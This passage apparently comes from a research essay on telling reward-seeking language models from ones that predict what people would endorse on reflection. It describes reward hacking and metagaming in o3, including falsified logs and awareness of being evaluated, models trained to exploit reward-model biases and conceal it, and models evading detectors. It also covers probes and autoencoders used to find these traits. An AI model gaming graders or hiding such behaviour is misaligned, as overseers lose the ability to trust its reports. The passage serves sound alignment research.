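Højmark and colleagues tested coding style and honesty. None of the experiments described so far, including theirs, used a grader swap on questions about what someone would want on reflection.

A developer could adapt the method by inventing a town. In one imaginary world, researchers have followed several hundred residents whose relatives asked them for large loans. After reading the accounts and taking a month to decide, nearly all of them kept their money, but graders of AI answers accept only "lend". In the opposite world, nearly all of the residents lent the money, and graders accept only "keep". The developer trains a copy of the model on each world, asks both copies about a new resident, and calculates

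rate of "lend" when graders accept "lend" and residents keep − rate of "lend" when graders accept "keep" and residents lend.

The residents take the place of the opposing party. An approval predictor would have a gap near +100 points, and an endorsement predictor a gap near −100.

This version would be harder to run than the original. Højmark and colleagues chose features of coding style that have no correct answer, whereas a model probably already has views about lending to relatives. The developer might begin with more mundane choices, such as whether a resident would rather rent a shop or a market stall. The documents would have to state the reflection procedure, or the model could assume that graders and residents had different procedures in mind and were both right. They would also have to explain that the graders saw only summaries, since a well-informed grader's opinion is evidence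 of what the residents would want.

The developer would also need control models. One could be trained to give whatever answers graders accept. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have released a model that exploits biases in reward models and conceals this, and it might serve as a rough substitute. A control model that gives the answers people would endorse on reflection would be harder to build, because it would have to be trained on the decisions of many real people who had gone through a reflection procedure.

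The original method can also miss a model that has absorbed its raters' caution as a habit. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader wants. If a model always advises people to keep their savings out of habit, new beliefs about graders would not change its advice. In the town experiment, this model would answer "keep" in both worlds. Its gap of zero would distinguish it from an endorsement predictor, and a letter swap would show that it ignores evidence about individuals.

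### Models that reason about their graders

A test that swaps the grader by changing what the model believes about it works only if the model has beliefs about graders, and some models clearly do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and returned 4.

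In March 2026 OpenAI published measurements of metagaming during the same o3 run. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. On capability tests this share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. It also rose on a task where reasoning length hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

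Incentives had a strong effect. In one test, the model was told that scoring too high would block its deployment, and during training it reasoned more and more often about being evaluated. This increase did not occur in a version where scoring too low would block deployment.

The training that followed, which included alignment training, had very uneven effects:

| Test | Metagaming, late in the capabilities run | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late run and released o3 |
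|---|---|---|---|
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given here |
| A quiz on which high scores block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% and 10.8% |
| Logs that the model is under pressure to falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% and 0.7% |

These figures cover only what the model wrote in its reasoning. On the falsified logs, the released model may have stopped having thoughts about oversight, or it may have stopped writing them down. OpenAI could not yet tell which, and researchers have begun to look for awareness of graders in models' internal activity instead. Written reasoning does not always show when a model is acting to satisfy a grader. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent.

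Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and about 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT replies. The samples came from different models, so the rates are not comparable. The tests with high rates were artificial and concerned cheating, sabotage and oversight. The figures make it plausible that a model asked about Maya would think about the rater, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it would.

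### Later answers from the same person

The swaps show what an answer depends on, but not whether it is right. They also require the tester to know which way the evidence points. She assumes that people are more willing to lend to someone they owe for past care, but some might be less willing, if they feel that money would demean that care. To check this, researchers need real people's decisions as a proxy for the right answer, which is unknown.

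One test is to ask the same person again later. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions for them in case they became unable to. They worked through five imaginary scenarios and could change their stated preferences between scenarios. Nine changed at least one preference, some partly to steer the agent's reasoning. A later answer can therefore be an instruction to the model rather than the result of reflection.

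Most people's wishes about end-of-life care seem to be stable over longer periods. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review that reached this conclusion, but adds that about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. If 30 people in 100 reversed a yes-or-no answer, a model that knew everyone's earlier answer perfectly would match only 70 of the later ones. The later answers are not necessarily more reflective. Someone may change her mind because she has thought harder, because she is in pain, or because she has got used to an illness that once frightened her.

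Deliberation studies at least document their procedure. The organisers ask people for their views, give them information and time to talk, and ask again. In the citizens' panel described earlier, support for resuming the construction project rose by 2.3 points. That rise could come from two or three people in a hundred changing their minds, or from 30 moving towards the project and about 28 moving away from it. A model could predict the overall rise exactly and still be wrong about almost everyone who changed their mind.

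Records of each person's answers would solve that problem but not others. Panel members hear what the organisers chose to tell them, in one order, and may hesitate to contradict the people they have been talking to. They also usually discuss public policy, where a person's memories and loyalties matter less than in a decision about her brother.

### Predicting what patients would want

Medicine has the most data on predicting another person's choices. The rule that a relative should choose as the patient would have chosen is called *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* defines the question as what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if she had been able to decide. This is close to Maya's question, but a patient who is able to decide can still do so without reflection, for example in a hurry or without understanding what recovery would be like.

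*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who were mostly relatives. The patients answered questions about imaginary situations, such as whether they would want doctors to restart their heart if they were in a coma after a stroke. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers and were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin. The studies had to use imaginary situations because patients who can no longer decide cannot give an answer to compare with the surrogate's prediction.

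A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median agreement of 71 per cent across studies, ranging from 33 to 100 per cent. Part of this spread may arise because nearly all patients answer some questions the same way. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered treatments for a stroke. Surrogates correctly predicted 96 per cent of the patients' choices between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always predicting "yes" would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time.

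Cohen's *kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect by chance if the surrogates had given the same number of yeses and noes without regard to the particular patient. In this case, the expected agreement is

0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 ≈ 0.951,

and so

kappa = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Raw agreement averaged 76.5 per cent, but kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the study's four choices. The surrogates mostly knew what people in general want. A model could also get a high score on easy questions about Maya by knowing what people in general want.

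Shalowitz and colleagues found something similar with a simple rule. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule uses no information about the individual patient, yet it was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, compared with 78.4 per cent for surrogates in the same scenarios. Both figures are well above 68 per cent, probably because the scenarios were easier than average.

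Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand doesn't reliably make surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit in the pooled studies, and *I Wish I Knew* reports that such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. Two small studies from the 1990s in the dementia review found that surrogates were more accurate after a discussion. In one, surrogates listened while the patient discussed her values with a member of the research team, which may reveal more than an ordinary conversation at home. The pooled evidence deserves more weight, but it does not rule out a benefit from discussions like that.

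When asked what a patient would want, some relatives may instead answer what would be best for the patient. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's wellbeing than on the patient's preferences. A daughter who does this isn't trying to win anyone's approval, but like a model that predicts what raters will accept, she presents the answer to one question as the answer to another.

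Models do about as well as relatives, or somewhat better. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, describes the prototype mentioned earlier, which was up to 70.6 per cent accurate. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, another on facts likely to be in a medical record, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. All three, even the demographic model, predicted better than the participants' partners did, so population patterns must account for a good deal of the success.

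Language models seem to be at a similar stage. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues write in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* that the models predicted average patient choices with about 70 per cent accuracy in earlier work, but that it is unclear whether they can predict the choices of individuals. Results from real clinics are lacking, and *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no clinic had adopted a preference predictor 18 years after the original proposal.

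Developers also have to decide what counts as the right answer. On a BMJ blog, the developers of a tool for resuscitation decisions ask whether to train it on the instruction a patient had on file, the one she would have wanted, or the one she and her doctor would probably have agreed on together. Hospitals have records of only the first. A tool trained on those records could become very accurate at predicting the instructions on file, including those a tired patient signed because her doctor recommended them.

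Existing data could still support a stricter test. From a survey like the Swiss one, a tester could pick pairs of people who match in age, sex, education and health but gave opposite answers about resuscitation, much as Maya and Nora share a summary but differ about the loan. A model that relies only on those shared facts has to give both people the same answer, so it gets exactly half of the answers right. A score reliably above 50 per cent would show that the model had used something particular to the person. But the answers it matched would still be survey answers, which people gave without the accounts, the conversation or the month.

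## What a model's internal states can show

A test of behaviour can show that the model gives the same answer about the loan whatever Maya's letters contain, but not whether the model worked out what she would endorse and then gave a different answer, or never worked it out. To tell which happened, researchers have to look at the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each fragment of text.

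Suppose the letters lead the model to estimate a 71 per cent chance that Maya would lend on reflection, while its training leads it to estimate a 10 per cent chance that the rater would accept "lend". To show the substitution from the model's internal states, a researcher would have to find both estimates, show that they are separate, and show that the answer depends on the 10 per cent estimate. Finding only the 10 per cent estimate would prove little, since an endorsement predictor may compute it too. The experiments described below tested for suppressed facts, hidden objectives, and awareness of tests or graders, but not for this pair of estimates.

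### Probes, and what raters' labels teach them

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. If h is the list of activations at one point in the text, a typical probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where σ is the same function as in the reward model's formula, and the researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. The weights pick out a *direction*, and p rises as the activations move along it.

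*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) derives such a direction from only 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, a probe using this direction separated benchmark questions from real users' prompts with an AUC above 0.7 in all six models studied. The AUC is the chance that a random benchmark question gets a more test-like score than a random user prompt, so guessing would give 0.5. Yet the probe's scores correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether a model wrote that it was being tested. Activations can therefore contain information that seldom appears in the text.

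A probe for what people would want on reflection also needs labels, and if raters supply them, the method is circular. On the thousand questions described earlier, the model's estimate of endorsement would match at most about 900 of the raters' labels, and its estimate of approval would match about 980. The best-fitting probe would therefore detect the approval estimate, and the researcher would conclude that the model "really believes" Maya would keep her savings.

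Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Split Personality Training*, when they trained models to review their own answers. If someone who saw only the answers could have written the example reviews, the easiest thing for the model to learn is to imitate that person. They therefore had another model write the reviews and gave it information that such a person would lack, namely which answers came from neutral instructions and which from instructions designed to provoke misbehaviour. For Maya, the equivalent would be labels from someone who knew what she decided after her month with the accounts.

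### Taking the raters out of the labels

Training the probe only on disagreement cases, labelled with people's later decisions as a stand-in for the truth, may not solve the problem for yes-or-no questions. In these cases the person's decision is always the opposite of the rater's verdict, so a probe could get every case right by reversing the approval estimate.

The researcher needs a balanced set instead, such as 160 people with 40 for each combination of what the person decided and what the rater would accept. The approval estimate, reversed or not, would then predict only 80 of the 160 decisions correctly. Matched pairs like Maya and Nora also work, because the rater's verdict is the same for both people in a pair.

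Even a perfect score on the balanced set could be misleading. If the people who lend are exactly those who owe an old debt of care, a probe that detects the debt will predict every decision, even if the model never worked out how the debt bears on the decision. The set should include people who lend but owe nothing, and people who owe a great deal but don't lend because they feel that money would demean the debt.

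Researchers can also train a probe on subjects where they know the truth and then apply it to other subjects. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, did this with two Qwen3 models, whose training makes them refuse questions or give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Each training pair contained the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. For one model, the probe identified false answers about censored subjects nearly as well as the model did when asked to check them, but it did less well for the other.

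A probe like this might flag "Maya would keep her savings safe" as false even if nobody had labelled a question about her. Nobody knows whether a direction learned from statements about whales would also work for statements about what a person would want.

Some methods use no labels. In 2023, after Christiano and colleagues had posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, Burns and colleagues showed that language models can represent the truth internally even when their answers are unreliable. Their method looks for a direction in the model's internal states that gives a statement and its negation consistent probabilities, so that the two don't both come out true. But the search could find either the approval estimate or the endorsement estimate, because both are equally consistent. One gives "she would lend" and "she would not lend" 10 and 90 per cent, and the other gives them 71 and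 29.

### Descriptions in words

A *natural language autoencoder* turns activations into short English descriptions, also without labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which the researchers measure as

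1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

A perfect match scores 1, and the researchers' autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions often include false details, such as quotations that aren't in the text, so the researchers trust general themes more than specifics and give more weight to claims that recur at several points.

The researchers tested whether descriptions of a model's activations captured something that affects its behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, a setup similar to the o3 case described earlier. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference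 between the two outputs to the model's activations at a single point in the prompt. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change to the activations did.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation. A postcode can identify a house without showing who lives there. They add that the edited activation might represent a belief about the reward, an instruction, or a leaning towards certain answers. This is a fair limit on what the experiment shows, and it matters more for the endorsement side of the substitution than for the approval side. A leaning towards "lend" is not an estimate of what Maya would want, but the main question about approval is whether information about the grader changes the answer.

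The tool also seems better at showing what a model has detected than why it gave its answer. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 wordings tried, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Descriptions might similarly show that a model has detected Maya's debt of care.

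In another test, Bazzani and Mossing gave the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model answered the last question wrongly, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed. A judge tried to predict the result from the descriptions. The prediction scores stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They also cite a study in which such tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The grader swap tests the same kind of question, whether a different grader would have changed the answer about Maya, so descriptions can't replace it.

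### Models with a known secret

Researchers can test a method by building a model with a hidden property they already know about. Early examples were the "quirky" models of Mallen and Belrose (2024). Simple probes could recover right answers from these models' activations even when the models gave wrong ones.

A later test model comes closer to predicting what raters will accept instead of what a person would want on reflection. Its makers trained it on documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. It aims for whatever the grader will score highly, although the biases have nothing to do with what anyone would want after thinking it over.

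Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent audit a version built on Claude Haiku 3.5. By using an autoencoder and talking to the model, the agent could discover that the model knew it was exploiting reward models' biases, even without access to the model's training data. An older tool, which breaks activations into a fixed set of features, did not help. The output of autoencoders that read a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the reward model, so an auditor who used only those autoencoders would have missed the common cause.

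Dietz and colleagues used the version that Sheshadri and colleagues released, which is built on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained an "honest persona" into a small set of extra weights, which stay off while the model answers and are then switched on to review the answer. The reviews covered equal numbers of answers with and without an invented bias.

| Reviewer | Biased answers it caught | Clean answers it passed |
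|---|---|---|
| The test model, without the honest persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which has never heard of the biases | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The test model with the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The difference between the last two rows is good evidence that the persona uses information inside the test model, since an outsider can't recognise an invented bias. A persona trained without examples of reward-seeking did equally well overall. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-14B, the persona was 90.6 per cent accurate on kinds of misbehaviour left out of its training, against 81.0 per cent for a probe. The best personas, however, processed the whole conversation again with the extra weights on. Those that used the unaltered activations were only 85 to 87 per cent accurate on the Llama test.

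Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, got GPT-4.1 to disclose secret objectives without using its activations. They trained it on 770 short exchanges in which the model answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether it was right. They then gave it long tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only one expensive airline, and told it to keep the objective confidential. The training raised the detection score, which is 1 when every secret is caught without a false alarm, from 0 to 0.98. Under further questioning, the model revealed 28 to 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training.

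But those objectives were written in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat something it could still read. A habit of giving raters the answers they accept comes from training, so the model has no such text to repeat. The censored models are a better comparison in this respect, because their developers trained them to suppress facts. Casademunt and colleagues asked 90 questions ten times each and counted how many of more than 1,500 known facts appeared in the answers. For one model, the share rose from 26 to 73 per cent after training on general examples of honesty. Those examples contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the model must already have known the facts. A developer could give her model the same training and ask about Maya again. If the answer changed to "lend", that would suggest a reporting failure, though the training could also have changed the model's estimate.

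A less encouraging result comes from *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to leave any mention of this out of its reasoning. The sign gave them a label for each prompt, and they checked whether three kinds of tool could predict it from earlier activations. The best version of each had a median AUC across four sets of prompts of

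- 0.661 for probes;
- 0.717 for a "lens" that translates activations into the words they make more likely;
- 0.632 for a model trained to answer questions about activations.

In one set, the prompt's opening word predicted the sign almost perfectly, so a high score could come from wording alone. Donnelly and colleagues consider their setting easy because the model relied on obvious cues. Whether a prompt is a test is probably also simpler for a model to represent than what one woman would decide after a month.

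A developer could eventually replace these comparisons by using the invented town to test methods for reading a model's internal states. She would train one model on records of what each resident decided after reflection, choosing decisions that no one could guess from the summaries, and then train it to give the raters' contrary answers. She would train a control model on the raters' answers but not the records. A sound method should recover the residents' decisions from the first model and do no better than chance on the control.

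### Traces of graders in Claude Opus 4.8

Researchers have also found signs of grader awareness in a model that was not built as a test case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, describes early training tasks in which the model wrote about a grader that the task had never mentioned. For instance, while adding a post to a business's scheduling tool, it listed what "the grader probably checks". Anthropic did not see clear cases of this in the final model.

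Anthropic then looked for similar thoughts that the model had not written down. It sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's reinforcement learning and used a natural language autoencoder to describe the activations at 50 random points in each. Another model judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader. It found such reasoning in around 5 per cent of episodes, even though the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model being trained had not written about it. A further check classed 0.5 per cent of all sampled episodes as exploitative, meaning that the model being trained seemed to be gaming the grader instead of doing the task as intended. That figure includes episodes in which the prompt did mention grading.

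Anthropic calls these results preliminary and doesn't trust them as precise rates. The true figure could be higher, since 50 points are a small part of a long episode. It could also be lower. If one description is enough to flag an episode, and the judge wrongly flags one description in a thousand, then false alarms alone would affect

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent

of episodes, assuming that the errors are independent. Anthropic has some evidence from other early experiments that the autoencoder is not simply inventing the awareness, so the finding is probably not all noise. It makes it more plausible that a model could consider Maya's rater without writing about her. But the figure is an average over training and may not hold for the final model.

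### Changing one estimate and watching the answer

To find out which estimate the answer depends on, a researcher can change one and leave the other alone. On the balanced set of 160 people, she could train one probe to predict their decisions and another to predict the raters' verdicts. If these have directions w_e and w_a, each scaled to length 1, she can remove the part of the approval direction that overlaps with endorsement:

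w = w_a − (w_a · w_e) w_e.

Adding a multiple of w to the activations should then raise the model's estimate of how acceptable "lend" is to the rater, without changing the endorsement probe's reading at that point. If the model now answers that Maya would lend, its answer depends on the approval estimate. Moving the activations along w_e, with its overlap with w_a removed, tests whether the answer depends on the endorsement estimate.

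This only works if the directions correspond to what the model uses, and changing activations can disturb a model in other ways. Anthropic suppressed three directions linked to awareness of being tested or watched in an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.8, across 200 simulated scenarios. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, but it also rose, by less, when Anthropic suppressed unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and one leaving. All the changes made the model's output worse. A test on Maya's loan would need similar controls, including unrelated questions whose answers should stay the same.

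Any of these methods can also become less reliable if researchers train the model against it, because the model can learn to avoid detection.

### Why a concept failure leaves less to find

Most of these methods look for a conflict between what the model represents and what it answers. That conflict exists in a reporting failure but not in a concept failure, where the model has no second estimate that could differ from its answer.

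| Method | Reporting failure | Concept failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on people's later decisions | Could find the estimate that Maya would lend | Finds separate facts about her at most |
| Probe for false statements | Could flag "she would keep her savings safe" | Does not react, because the model represents the answer as true |
| Natural language autoencoder | Could mention both her likely decision and the rater's objection | May describe the rater's verdict as Maya's wish |
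| Honest persona or self-report training | Could admit that the answer was not the model's best estimate | Repeats the answer in good faith |
| Changing the approval estimate | Changes the answer | Changes the answer |

Dietz and colleagues similarly found that their honest persona was bad at detecting made-up statistics unless they trained it specifically on that problem. They suggest that the model may invent a figure without ever representing it as false, so the persona has nothing to report.

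Another weakness of the autoencoder is that its verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes. If that model represents Maya's wishes and the rater's verdict as the same thing, the copy probably does too, and its description may mislabel one as the other.

Changing the approval estimate is the exception, since it doesn't require the model to have any other estimate. Raters' labels are the right training data for this probe, because it is meant to predict raters' verdicts. If moving the activations along this probe's direction changes the answer, and a probe trained on real decisions finds nothing, the most likely explanation is a concept failure. But the model may still represent Maya's decision in a form that a simple probe can't detect.
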